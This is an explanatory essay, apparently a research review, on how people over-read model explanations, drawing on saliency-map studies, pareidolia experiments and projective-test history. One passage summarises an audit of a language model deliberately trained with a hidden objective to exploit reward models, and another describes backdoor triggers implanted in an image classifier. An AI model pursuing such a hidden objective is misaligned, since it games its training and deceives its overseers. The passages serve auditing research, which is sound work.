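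However, survey respondents who saw rearranged charts were much less confident that the model was reasonable, and Kaur and colleagues conclude that the mere existence of a chart doesn't convince people. More surprisingly, both groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. Those who saw the rearranged charts noticed that something was odd and blamed the model, when the researchers had changed only the charts. Their belief about the model was false, but it was a fair inference for anyone who had no reason to suspect the tool.

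The doubt also had little effect on what people recommended. The groups didn't differ significantly in how ready for use they rated the model, and about two thirds of all participants rated it as more ready than not. Many gave reasons unrelated to the charts, such as good performance figures or their own experience.

Neither group should have been so positive, because both conditions used a model with planted faults. Kaur and colleagues had interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work and built similar problems into the census data. For example, people often fill in missing ages with the average, so the researchers changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of those with high incomes. The model then learned to predict high incomes at exactly age 38.

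Before the survey, the researchers watched 11 data scientists explore the same data with the same tools. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem, but on average they noticed only 2.5 of the six. Four noticed the problem with age. One person who saw the spike at 38 wasn't sure of the reason, but commented that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The chart was faithful, since the model did treat 38 as special, but the mistake was to take this bug as a fact about income. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

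Everyone in that exercise worked with the tools, so we can't tell from it whether the charts made people less critical. A later experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), *Interpretability Gone Bad*, compared work with and without interpretability tools. The 119 practitioners spent a fifth as much time on the task when they had the tools, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The explanations seem to have replaced checks that people would otherwise have made. Skipping checks is a different failure from reading too much into a chart, though the two can easily occur together.

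### Looking for defects with heatmaps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. One model was normal. In the other cases, the model had learned to rely on the background, had learned from wrong labels, had lost the trained weights of its top layer, or was tested on breeds absent from its training data.

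People firmly rejected the faulty models in three of these four cases, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely gave the heatmap as their reason. The exception was the model that relied on the background. Most people said its heatmap failed to highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some people still recommended the model. Its median rating was 2 with two of the heatmap methods, compared with 4 for the normal model. With the third method, both models had a median rating of 3.

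Participants saw the evidence of the fault but gave it too little weight, which is odd if we expect people to read too much into heatmaps. Perhaps they weren't sure what a highlighted background meant, or whether it mattered for a customer. People may over-interpret a map that matches their expectations and dismiss one that doesn't, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

A planted fault also lets researchers check whether an explanation shows the fault at all. Adebayo and colleagues trained a simpler network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images of birds against sky and dogs in front of bamboo. When shown empty backgrounds, the network told sky from bamboo forest with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. The heatmaps did emphasise the background. When the planted fault was wrong labels, however, the heatmap for a mislabelled training image looked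 much like the one from a network that had learned the correct label, so readers can't be blamed for missing that fault.

Everyone in the study saw both the predictions and the heatmaps. Without a group that saw only the predictions, we have to rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people know what dogs look like. Someone who can't judge the predictions, for example on an unfamiliar kind of medical scan, might rely much more on the heatmap.

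### Faults that readers don't know to look for

Confirming a suspected fault is much easier than finding an unsuspected one. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up by Adebayo, makes this distinction. Explanations have often revealed a misleading signal that somebody already suspected, but the methods seem to struggle when the signal is unexpected. Somebody who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can look for it in a heatmap, while somebody without that suspicion has to notice the snow, think of it as a possible cause and rule out the alternatives. Published examples of a heatmap exposing a fault may therefore make the method look more useful than it would be in an ordinary inspection.

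In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues tested how well synthetic images help people find unknown faults. They implanted 12 triggers in an image classifier, so that it gave an answer the researchers had chosen whenever a trigger appeared in a photograph. The triggers included small added pictures, textures and everyday objects such as forks. Participants looked at images that various tools had generated from the network, including feature visualizations, and tried to pick the trigger from a list. They identified it far more often with some tools than with others.

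Even this was easier than a real search, because the right answer was on the list. Someone who saw only a vague brown shape could pick "fork" if no other option fitted. And since every question had a trigger, nobody could falsely report one in a clean network.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones in ways that are hard to correct for. Experimenters need to score the answers, so they usually plant something with a name, such as a fork or a blue sky. A natural fault may be a combination of many weak cues that nobody has a word for, which people would probably find harder to identify. But a planted trigger can also be unusually hard to find, if the network stores it in a way that ordinary training wouldn't and the tools were designed for ordinary networks. So we can't use the success rate on planted faults to estimate how often people would find natural ones. These tests are safer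 for comparing tools or groups of readers on the same fault. The objection applies less to the faults that Kaur and colleagues planted, which copied mistakes that data scientists actually make.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training, even when this didn't help the user. Four teams, unaware of this objective, then investigated the model for worrying behavior and its causes. The three teams that also had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

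This is the most encouraging result for expert readers, because they had no list to choose from and had to describe the objective in their own words. But it provides little evidence about how accurately people read any one kind of explanation. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoder features with conversations and searches of the training data, so they could test a suspicion from one source against another. The study also had only four teams and one model, and it couldn't measure false alarms because no team investigated an ordinary model.

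## What research on pareidolia shows about seeing patterns in noise

Pareidolia is seeing a meaningful image, such as a face, in a random or unrelated pattern, such as a cloud or a slice of toast. Psychologists study it by showing people images with nothing hidden in them. When people expect to find faces in random noise, many report seeing some, and the images they pick depend partly on what they have in mind.

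### The pure-noise task

In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) made 480 images by scattering dark blobs of three sizes at random. They asked students to press one key if they thought there could be a face in the image and another if not. They told the students that the task would get very hard, that people can be quite accurate even when they feel they are guessing, and that about half of the answers should be "face".

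The students began with 80 training images, half of which contained a real face that was obvious at first and fainter later. The researchers then stopped including faces without telling them. The students saw 40 more training images before the 480 pure-noise images, each of which stayed on screen for at most 0.6 seconds.

The 229 students reported a face in 32% of the 480 images. Another 211 students, who had trained on letters, looked for letters in the same images and reported a letter in 36% of them. Afterwards, the vast majority were convinced that some of the images had contained what they were looking for. A few guessed that none had and never reported anything.

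Jiangang Liu and colleagues got similar figures in 2014 with people in a brain scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*, participants reported faces in 34% of the pure-noise images and letters in 38%. The right fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to real faces, was more active when they reported a face. This suggests at least some of the reports were more than guesses. However, *Illusory face detection in pure noise images* (2019) used the same kind of task with nine people, and only four of them showed activity in face-selective areas.

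The training data from *Faces in the mist* show how much the false alarms depended on the situation. The training blocks also included pure-noise images, so we can compare how often people reported something in noise before and after the real faces and letters disappeared:

| Block | Images with a real face or letter | False alarms, faces | False alarms, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy training | Half | 5% | 7% |
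| Hard training | Half | 6% | 10% |
| Pure-noise training | None | 29% | 32% |
| Main experiment | None | 39% | 38% |

The figures in the last row are higher than those for all students because they exclude students who missed most of the obvious targets or reported fewer than five in the main experiment.

The type of noise stayed the same throughout. While half of the images contained a real face, students could answer "face" half the time without calling any noise a face. Once the faces were gone, they could keep answering "face" about half the time only by accepting weaker evidence. In signal detection terms, the amount of evidence they required fell by roughly 1.4 standard deviations.

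Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues (2023), in *No common factor for illusory percepts*, used Liu's images but did not tell participants that half the images contained a target, because they wanted to reduce the pressure to report things participants hadn't seen. The 82 participants looked for faces in one part of the experiment and letters in another, with the same noise images in both. Their false-alarm rate for the two tasks together was only about 10%, and 25 of them had no false alarms.

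The change of instructions may explain much of this drop, but Lhotka and colleagues also showed the images for a shorter time, and they mention the monitor and surroundings as other possible causes. Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020) tested the effect of instructions more directly in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*. They told one group that about half of the images would contain a face, and told another to report a face only if they thought they had really seen one. The second group reported fewer faces, but the evidence for a difference was weak.

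### Recovering the face people had in mind

Someone who reports a face in pure noise could be guessing. Gosselin and Schyns tested this in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003). They showed people white noise, in which every point is random. The participants firmly believed that they saw the letter S or, in a second experiment, a smile on a face. Gosselin and Schyns worked out from the answers what the participants had been looking for.

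Schyns, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, explain how the method works when people look for a whole face:

1. The experimenter fills a grid of small squares with black and white at random, and tells the participant that half of the images hide a face.
2. The participant compares each image with their own idea of a face. By chance, some images match it slightly better than others, for example because there are more dark squares where the eyes would be. The participant tends to call these images faces.
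3. The experimenter averages all the images that the participant called faces, and separately averages the rest.
4. The experimenter subtracts the second average from the first, square by square.

If the participant had answered at random, both averages would be close to an even grey and the subtraction would leave almost nothing. But suppose that nᵢ is +1 when square i is white and −1 when it is black, and that tᵢ is how light or dark that square is in the participant's mental template. If the participant says "face" whenever the sum of all the products tᵢnᵢ is high enough, then on average

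(mean of nᵢ in "face" images) − (mean of nᵢ in the others) ≈ k · tᵢ

where k is a positive number that is the same for every square. The subtraction therefore produces a copy of the template, although no image contained a face.

The differences are tiny, so the method needs a lot of images. With a grid of 32 by 43 squares, a perfectly consistent participant who gives every square equal weight and says "face" half the time would produce a difference of about 0.04 for each square. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.02 after 10,000 images, and about 0.09 after 480.

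Smith, Gosselin and Schyns ran this experiment in 2012 with five people, who each judged more than 10,000 images. Neuroskeptic, in *The Hidden Face Within*, reports that the participants called 44% of the images faces and were shocked to learn that none of them contained one. The subtraction produced a fairly clear face for two participants, a less coherent one for another two, and nothing much for the fifth.

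Someone who thinks a blurry difference image looks like a face could be experiencing pareidolia too. The researchers marked which squares differed significantly between the two averages. This shows that the answers weren't random, but not that those squares form a face.

Rieth and colleagues showed the same 480 images to hundreds of people and pooled their answers, so that no one had to view thousands of images. People tended to report faces in images with dark patches in certain places, but these places were scattered and formed no obvious face. In another experiment, the researchers drew a head-sized oval on every image, and people tended to report faces when there were dark patches roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be. Without the oval, people may have seen small faces all over the image, and averaging would have blurred them together. Different people may also have expected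 faces in different places.

Salge and colleagues tried the same analysis on groups of 42 and 37 people and found no pattern. They concluded that face-like patterns in the noise didn't explain the reports. The result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Rieth and colleagues also found no recognisable face without the oval, even with 173 people in the equivalent analysis.

### Interpretation or automatic detection

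There are two main accounts of why people see faces that aren't there. In one, people actively interpret an ambiguous image, guided by what they expect. In the other, the brain has a fast, automatic face detector that is biased toward false alarms over missed faces.

Saurels, Peluso and Taubert (2024), in *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision*, tested whether people see illusory faces through careful interpretation or through a detector that works on coarse shapes. They reasoned that careful interpretation needs the fine detail of central vision, so if it produces the illusion, illusory faces should have less effect further from the centre of gaze. A coarse-shape detector should still respond there.

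The 24 participants saw two photographs at once, one of food and one of a man-made object, and had to look at the food as fast as possible. Some of the food happened to look as if it had a face, and the researchers matched each of these items with an ordinary one of the same type. Nobody had to look for faces in this part of the experiment. When the photographs were 10.8 degrees from the centre of gaze, participants looked towards the food sooner if it had an illusory face, but at 6.5 degrees the illusory faces made no difference.

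This result supports the automatic detector, but 6.5 degrees is already well outside the sharpest part of vision. The experiment compared two distances in the periphery, so it didn't test what happens when people look straight at an object. People can also move their eyes towards a face-like object without being aware of a face. Saurels and colleagues accept that both accounts may be right, with a fast detector reacting first and slower interpretation determining what the person sees. For instance, macaques look preferentially at illusory faces, but macaques that have learned to pick out faces don't pick out illusory ones.

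Other evidence is also mixed. *Faces in Places* (2011) used patches of video that a simple face-detection program had mistaken for faces. When people had to look quickly towards a face, they chose these patches over similar ones 55.5% of the time. The effect was small, but all eight participants showed it, and expectation could not have caused the program's mistakes. But *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) recorded from eight macaques and found that the responses of face cells depended more on an object's parts than on whether those parts were arranged like a face.

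The two accounts may also fit different tasks. A photograph of a face-like pepper has something like two eyes and a mouth, so an automatic face detector could react to it whatever the person expects. But such a detector can't explain why some people find letters in the same noise where others find faces.

### Who reports more, and in which images

People differ a lot in how often they see faces in noise. Salge and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 people, who reported faces in anywhere from about 8% to more than 50% of the noise images. In their own first experiment, people who rated their mental imagery as more vivid tended to report more faces (a rank correlation of 0.32), though the link was weaker among those given the less suggestive instructions. Participants rated their imagery after the task, so reporting many faces could have affected their ratings. But the correlation was about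 as strong in a later experiment with moving noise, in which people rated their imagery first.

It is hard to tell whether people who report many faces are worse at distinguishing faces from noise (lower sensitivity) or more willing to say yes (a looser criterion). Researchers can't calculate either measure from the main part of a pure-noise task, because it has no real faces and therefore no hit rate. Salge and colleagues calculated both from the training images, but neither reliably predicted how many faces people reported later.

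Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016), in *You Don't See What I See*, showed 197 participants both pure noise and images that contained something, so they could measure both sensitivity and criterion. Participants also answered questions about schizotypy, a personality dimension whose "positive" form includes unusual perceptual experiences and mild delusion-like beliefs. Healthy people who scored high on it saw more complex meaning in pure noise. They were readier to report seeing something (a looser criterion) and worse at telling images from noise (lower sensitivity). Not all results agree. *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia* (2022) mentions a sample of young adults in which schizotypy was unrelated to face pareidolia.

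There may not be a general tendency towards pareidolia. Lhotka and colleagues also showed their participants photographs of clouds, woods and objects, and counted how many hidden faces, animals and bodies they found. People who found more tended to have more delusion-like ideas (a correlation of 0.36), but the number they found wasn't significantly correlated with their false alarms in noise. The study could easily have missed a link, though, because so many people had few or no false alarms.

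Pareidolia also depends on the image, and should be most common at a middle level of complexity. A few large blobs can't form two eyes and a mouth. In very fine noise, large shapes rarely stand out because light and dark average out. The average brightness of an eye-sized area covering 100 random squares varies only a tenth as much as the brightness of a single square. There is little direct evidence for a peak at middle complexity. Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026), in *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, found no reliable difference between how many things people saw in white noise and in photographs of natural scenes, but they didn't vary complexity step by step.

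### What carries over to explanations

No study seems to have tested the same people on both pareidolia and reading model explanations, so any link between the two is an inference. The best-supported part of that inference is that people can see a pattern in noise because they expect it. Someone looking at a feature visualization usually expects something, because they know that the network classifies animals or have already read a proposed label for the unit. Feature visualizations may also encourage pareidolia, because the constraints that suppress fine noise leave larger shapes for people to interpret.

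In experiments on superstitious perception, the images were random, but participants chose among them systematically enough for researchers to reconstruct what they were looking for. Consistent choices therefore don't by themselves show that the images contain a pattern. If a reader regularly picks out heatmaps that seem to show a model relying on ears, the regularity may come from the reader's own idea of what matters.

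The jump in false alarms when the real faces disappeared may be the most relevant result for everyday interpretability work. After labelling a batch of features with obvious themes, a researcher may accept weaker patterns in a more obscure batch without noticing, if they expect about as many features to make sense. An experimenter can measure such false alarms with shuffled explanations, but the rate will depend on how many genuine explanations participants expect.

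Most noise tasks also differ from reading an explanation in important ways. People get one short look and answer yes or no, whereas someone reading an explanation can study it and check it against other evidence. More time doesn't stop people from seeing things, though. When Göbel and colleagues gave 81 people five minutes with each image, participants typically drew and named nine things per image, most often animals. But the researchers had told them to let their imagination run free, so they could come up with many interpretations without believing that any of them was really in the image.

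Explanations also usually contain some signal. Borowski's participants could not have done so well if the feature visualizations had been pure noise. When there is a signal, knowing what to look for can help people recognise a faint but real pattern. A pure-noise task measures only the harm that expectation does.

Pareidolia is a better comparison for some model explanations than for others. A feature visualization with eye-like spots could trigger a face detector in the viewer's brain, if people have one. When a heatmap highlights a cat's ears, the ears are in the image, so seeing them isn't pareidolia. Noise experiments don't test what people conclude about the model from such a heatmap.

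Researchers could test the link by giving people a noise task and a mix of genuine and shuffled explanations, then checking whether people with more false alarms on one also have more on the other. In Lhotka's study, participants' results on two pareidolia tasks were not clearly related, which is some reason to expect a weak correlation here.

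## What projective tests show about expert interpretation

In a projective test, a person responds to ambiguous material, such as an inkblot, and a psychologist interprets the responses as evidence about the test-taker's personality. The test-taker is supposed to see things that aren't there, so the risk of over-interpretation lies with the psychologist, whereas in the pareidolia experiments it lay with the people looking at the noise. The psychologist is in roughly the same position as a researcher who looks at a feature visualization and infers what a unit does. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of mistake since the 1960s.

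### How the tests work

The Rorschach test, which the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published in 1921, consists of ten symmetrical inkblots. The psychologist hands them over one at a time and asks "What might this be?", then asks what made the blot look that way. Besides what the person sees, the examiner codes things such as which part of the blot the person used, whether they used the white space, how well the object fits the shape, and whether other people often see the same thing (Burin, Pignolo and colleagues, 2019, *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion*).

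The psychologist then turns these codes into claims about the person. According to The New York Review of Books, Rorschach thought people who interpreted the white spaces were probably troublemakers and people who hesitated over the coloured cards were repressing emotion.

In the Draw-a-Person test, people draw a person on a blank sheet of paper, then another of the opposite sex. Psychologists commonly look for "signs" in the drawings. Scientific American's *What's Wrong with This Picture?* gives the examples of large eyes for paranoia, long neckties for sexual aggression and missing facial features for depression.

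Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000) explain in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* that these tests rely on the idea that people's personalities, needs and experiences influence how they interpret ambiguous material, so an expert should be able to infer these from the interpretation. Few psychologists dispute this influence, but the inference is much harder because the same response can have many causes. For example, someone may draw large eyes because they distrust people or because they lack the skill to draw eyes well.

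### Signs that students found in random pairings

*Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes a 1967 experiment in which the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman tested where such signs come from. The Chapmans first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing go with which symptoms or traits. The clinicians largely agreed with one another. For example, 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasized head to intelligence. Manuals for the test listed similar signs, but many earlier studies had looked for these associations and failed to find them.

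The Chapmans then showed drawings to students. Each drawing came with two statements about the person who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered six symptoms that the clinicians had mentioned, and the Chapmans assigned them to drawings at random, so that no symptom was correlated with any feature of the drawings. Afterwards, the students said which features they had seen with each symptom. They reported the same signs as the clinicians, including unusual eyes for suspiciousness and broad shoulders for worry about manliness.

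This mistake is called an illusory correlation, which means seeing an association that is absent, weaker than believed, or the reverse of the real one. The students could not have learned the association from the drawings, and they had no clinical training. It most likely came from the meanings of the words, since people already connect eyes with watching and watching with suspicion.

One objection is that the students may have forgotten most of the pairings and made reasonable guesses, without misperceiving anything. But the illusion persisted when the Chapmans made the real association negative, the opposite of what the students reported. A clinician who recalls patients in this way will come to believe in the sign whether the mistake happens while looking or while remembering.

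### Why the mistake feels like experience

To find out whether unusual eyes go with suspiciousness, a clinician needs four numbers. Here is a hypothetical set for 100 patients:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual eyes | 24 | 16 |
| Ordinary eyes | 36 | 24 |

Of the 40 patients who drew unusual eyes, 24 (60%) are suspicious. Of the 60 who drew ordinary eyes, 36 (also 60%) are suspicious, so the eyes carry no information about suspiciousness. But the clinician has seen 24 suspicious patients draw unusual eyes, and those cases are memorable because they fit the theory. Watts and colleagues cite research showing that people mostly judge an association from the top left cell, which here holds those 24 patients, and neglect the other three cells.

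King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, suggest several ways this could happen. People may look only for the associations that the meanings of the words suggest. They may also interpret ambiguous drawings to fit those associations, give more weight to cases that fit, or remember those cases better. The Chapmans' experiment doesn't show which of these matters most, and they could all contribute.

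A researcher who labels a unit only from its top examples has a similar problem, because the unit is active in all of them.

### Real associations that people overlooked

In 1969, the Chapmans repeated the study with the Rorschach test. They asked clinicians which answers were signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder. Most clinicians named answers with an obvious connection to their idea of homosexuality, such as feminine clothing, genitals or the anus. Students then saw Rorschach answers paired with statements about the people who gave them. As before, the answers and statements were not associated, but the students reported the same signs the clinicians had named.

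The title of the 1969 paper calls illusory correlation "an obstacle to the use of valid psychodiagnostic signs". Earlier research had found some less obvious answers that homosexual and heterosexual men gave at different rates. The Chapmans' experiments suggested that people who expect the obvious signs can fail to notice real associations in the data they see. Expectation can therefore lead a person both to report a false sign and to stop looking for the true one.

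King and Koehler tested what happens when a real association contradicts the expected one. Their participants knew nothing about graphology, which is meant to reveal personality from handwriting. The participants studied 40 handwriting samples, each paired with an invented personality profile, and then judged how strongly various features and traits went together. The pairings were random in the first experiment, but in the second, King and Koehler planted very strong correlations. For some participants, large handwriting went with egotism, as graphologists say it does (r = .98, where 1 is a perfect correlation). For others, it went equally strongly with modesty.

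In both experiments, people's judgements leaned towards the graphologists' claims, even after King and Koehler allowed for the real correlations. This adds to the Chapmans' result by showing that expectations can affect what people report even when they have a nearly perfect pattern in front of them, and not only when there is nothing to find.

### More training and more agreement

In 1976, Dowling and Graham tested whether experts make this mistake less often than students. They used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire with scales for conditions such as depression. The MMPI isn't a projective test, but the procedure was similar. Two groups of students studied the names of MMPI scales paired with descriptions of behavior, such as "often complains about his health". Each description was paired equally often with every scale. One group was undergraduates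 who had learned only the names of the scales, and the other was graduate students who had completed a course on the MMPI.

The undergraduates reported a nonexistent association for six of the ten descriptions, and the graduate students did so for nine. This may be because the course had taught the graduate students what each scale means, which gave them more expectations to apply. But the difference is only three descriptions, the groups may have differed in other ways, and a course is not the same as years of practice. The result is better evidence that training doesn't protect people from illusory correlation than that training makes it worse.

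Experts can also agree with each other and still be wrong. King and Koehler report averages from a review of graphology, in which graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated at .42 and untrained people's at .30. But the correlation between graphologists' inferences and the writers' actual personalities was at most about .12. Much of this agreement could come from ordinary associations between words, which nearly everybody shares. Shared associations may also explain why many of Levy's participants gave the same wrong answers about reasoning text. If three researchers independently give a feature the same label, it may only mean that they have similar ideas about what its top examples have in common.

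### The Nuremberg records

The best-known dispute about expectation in Rorschach testing concerns the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. The American psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave them the test in prison. In the lecture *Anatomy of Malice*, Dimsdale (2013) quotes some of their answers to the second card. Hermann Göring saw two dancing figures. Hans Frank, who had governed occupied Poland, saw "my darling bears" and a ballerina. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, said "a butterfly" and refused to elaborate.

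Kelley and Gilbert both knew the men well but reached different conclusions. Kelley thought similar people could be found in any country, "behind big desks deciding big affairs", while Gilbert thought the defendants were narcissistic psychopaths. By Dimsdale's account, Kelley knew the Rorschach well and got on with Göring, while Gilbert had little experience with the test and loathed the defendants. So interpreters who knew whose record they were reading could each find what fitted their own view of the men, and were not all pushed in the same direction.

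The records stayed unpublished for about 30 years, partly because Kelley and Gilbert quarrelled over them. In 1975, Florence Miale, a Rorschach expert, and Michael Selzer, a political scientist, published the answers of 16 defendants with an analysis. They knew whose answers they were reading, and concluded that the men formed a distinct group with many psychopathic traits. According to Neuroskeptic's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*, they took the dancing figures Göring saw as evidence of a "hypomanic defense", and the figures' red hats as evidence of a preoccupation with status. It is hard to see what answer from Göring would have made Miale and Selzer doubt their conclusion.

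Molly Harrower, another leading Rorschach expert, ran a better test in 1976. *The Legacy of Hermann Rorschach and His Inkblots* (Shantz, Cravero and Newman, 2024) describes how she mixed eight of the Nazi records with records from Unitarian ministers and psychiatric outpatients, and removed the names. She asked ten experts to sort the records into meaningful groups, but they could not, even with a list of possible groups that included war criminals and clergy. According to Neuroskeptic, they identified the war criminals no better than chance.

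The study had only eight records and ten experts, so it could have missed a subtle difference. But if the Nazi records had been as distinctive as Miale and Selzer claimed, at least some of the experts should have noticed.

Harrower's test leaves open whether the records contain information about individual defendants. Zillmer, Archer and Castino (1989), in *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals*, argued that earlier interpreters had inferred too much from the answers and had missed real differences between the men by trying to fit them all into one "Nazi personality". Zillmer and colleagues rescored the records with a standard system and interpreted them with software. They found that no single disorder fitted all the men and that the degree of disturbance varied among them.

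The two mistakes can easily have the same cause, since someone looking for what the Nazis had in common will tend to ignore how they differed. A fixed scoring system reduces this problem because it applies the same rules to every record. But only a comparison with independent evidence can show whether the scores are right about any of the men.

At Nuremberg, an autopsy seemed to confirm one Rorschach interpretation. Robert Ley, who had run the Nazi labour organization, killed himself before the trial. Kelley had already reported that Ley's Rorschach answers showed damage to the frontal lobes, and a neuropathologist who examined the brain found long-standing degeneration there. Kelley presented this as a chance to check his Rorschach findings. But he also knew that Ley had an old head injury, and Ley had a stammer and drank heavily. A psychiatrist could have suspected brain damage without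 the test, so Kelley's apparently correct diagnosis tells us little about whether the test can detect it.

### The dispute over validity

Zillmer and colleagues used the Comprehensive System, a scoring system that the psychologist John Exner published in 1974. Before then, American psychologists had used five systems that were hard to compare. Exner combined them into one, with fixed rules for giving and scoring the test, so later psychologists could test the same scores in different studies.

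Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb concluded in 2000 that a small number of Rorschach scores were valid, meaning they measured what psychologists used them to measure, but that the large majority lacked support. The evidence for drawing tests was weaker still. Even the valid scores seldom added much to what a psychologist could learn from an interview or questionnaire.

*What's Wrong with This Picture?*, which Lilienfeld helped write, mentions a 1999 study of 123 volunteers at a blood bank. One in six had Rorschach scores that supposedly indicated schizophrenia. If hardly any of the volunteers had schizophrenia, the false-alarm rate was about 17%.

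That rate matters more in practice than it may seem to in a study, as Lilienfeld and colleagues explain. Researchers often test a score on groups of equal size, half with a condition and half without. Most conditions are much rarer than that. If h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of people who have the condition, the proportion of positive results that are correct is

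hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

Suppose that a score detects 80% of people with schizophrenia and wrongly flags one in six people without it. If half of the people in a study have schizophrenia, 83% of the positive results are correct. If 1% have it, only about 5% are correct. The score distinguishes the two groups equally well in both cases.

Defenders of the Rorschach reply that critics have understated the evidence for it. The most important study on their side is a 2013 meta-analysis by Mihura and colleagues, which pooled earlier results for the 65 main variables in Exner's system. Ales, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?*, report that 26 variables had good or excellent support (a correlation of at least .21) when researchers compared them with outside evidence rather than self-reports. The overall correlation was .27, which Ales and colleagues consider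 typical of psychological tests.

Shantz and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as damaging, because only 13 of the 65 variables had excellent support (a correlation above .33). Both descriptions are accurate. About two fifths of the variables had at least good support, so a psychologist who used all 65 would have relied on many that lacked good support.

A correlation of .27 is also modest, since it means the two measures share about 7% of their variation (.27 squared). For comparison, *The Validity of the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory* reanalysed an older meta-analysis and found that the Rorschach explained 8–13% of the variation in outside measures, while the MMPI explained 23–30%.

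The two sides also disagree about how to interpret self-reports. Burin and colleagues note that Rorschach scores correlate at only .08 with people's answers about themselves, and suggest that the test may provide information that questionnaires miss. The better results with outside evidence support this possibility for some scores. But a score that measured nothing would also have a correlation near zero with self-reports, so the low correlation alone is not evidence for the test.

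The meta-analysis changed some critics' minds. In 1999, Garb had called for psychologists to stop using the Rorschach in clinics and courts until there was better evidence. In 2015, he and other critics withdrew this recommendation for four scores, which they called the "Cognitive Quartet", but not for the rest of the test. They accepted that the four scores provide valid information about cognitive ability and impairment. Lilienfeld and his co-authors had already accepted that the Rorschach can help detect schizophrenia and other conditions that involve disordered thinking.

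Meyer and Mihura, both on Ales's team, helped develop a successor to Exner's system, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System, which drops scores that lack support. They have an interest in the outcome, but critics had also asked for those scores to be dropped. Considerable disagreement remains. Ales and colleagues call the Rorschach one of the most widely used psychological tests, while Shantz and colleagues write that psychologists rarely use it today.

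### What validity belongs to

Whether a projective test such as the Rorschach is valid depends on which score a psychologist uses and for what purpose, so Lilienfeld and colleagues refused to judge each test as simply valid or invalid. Some measures taken from drawings of people, for example, may be moderately good indicators of artistic ability or intelligence but useless as indicators of mental illness. Garb, Wood and colleagues likewise advise psychologists to learn which individual scores are valid, so that they can avoid the others.

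Standard scoring made it possible to test which scores were valid, but did not ensure that any of them were. Exner's rules covered scores that later research supported as well as scores that it did not. Researchers could tell them apart only by comparing each score with something outside the test, such as a diagnosis made without it.

Interpretability methods also need to be judged separately for each use. Feature visualizations helped people tell which photographs activate a unit strongly and which weakly, but helped little when people had to predict how covering part of a photograph would change the activation. This is a reason to trust the visualizations for the first task but not the second. A single label such as "interpretable" or "uninterpretable" would hide that difference.

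### Where the comparison with interpretability holds

A psychologist interpreting a drawing and a researcher interpreting a feature visualization both infer something hidden from rich, ambiguous material, and both are likely to prefer an interpretation that resembles what they see. A clinician connects large eyes with suspicion, just as a researcher might mistake GoogLeNet's fur channel for a detector of dogs' heads. A plausible but false interpretation can stop either of them from looking for a better one.

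Researchers can also repeat the clinicians' mistake of treating expert opinion as the standard. *Black Box Model Explanations and the Human Interpretability Expectations* (2022) compared several explanation methods for a model that makes predictions about homicides, and ranked them partly by how well their results matched what human specialists expected. The specialists did not fully agree, so no method could have matched them all. Even if they had agreed, a match would show only that an explanation was plausible. By that standard, the 91% agreement among the Chapmans' clinicians could have validated the link between eyes and suspiciousness.

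Leavitt and Morcos warn that relying on intuition in this way has already led to illusory progress in interpretability. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but as a source of hypotheses to test. The history of the Rorschach supports this advice, since at least some of its scores held up when tested.

Base rates also affect how often an interpretation is right. If one feature in a thousand involves deception, a reader who usually recognises such features but sometimes sees deception in others will be wrong most of the time when they report finding one. The same reader would look reliable in an experiment where half of the features involve deception.

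### Where it fails

The biggest difference is that researchers can test an interpretation of a network by changing the network itself. They can suppress a feature and run the model again on the same input, with everything else unchanged, as in the test of the mislabelled "coffee" feature. A psychologist who thinks a patient draws large eyes out of suspicion has no equivalent test, because the psychologist can't remove the suspicion and ask for another drawing.

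Researchers can also compare a network with a copy that has random weights. Psychologists have no equivalent for people, and the closest they can come is something like Harrower's test, with records from other patients.

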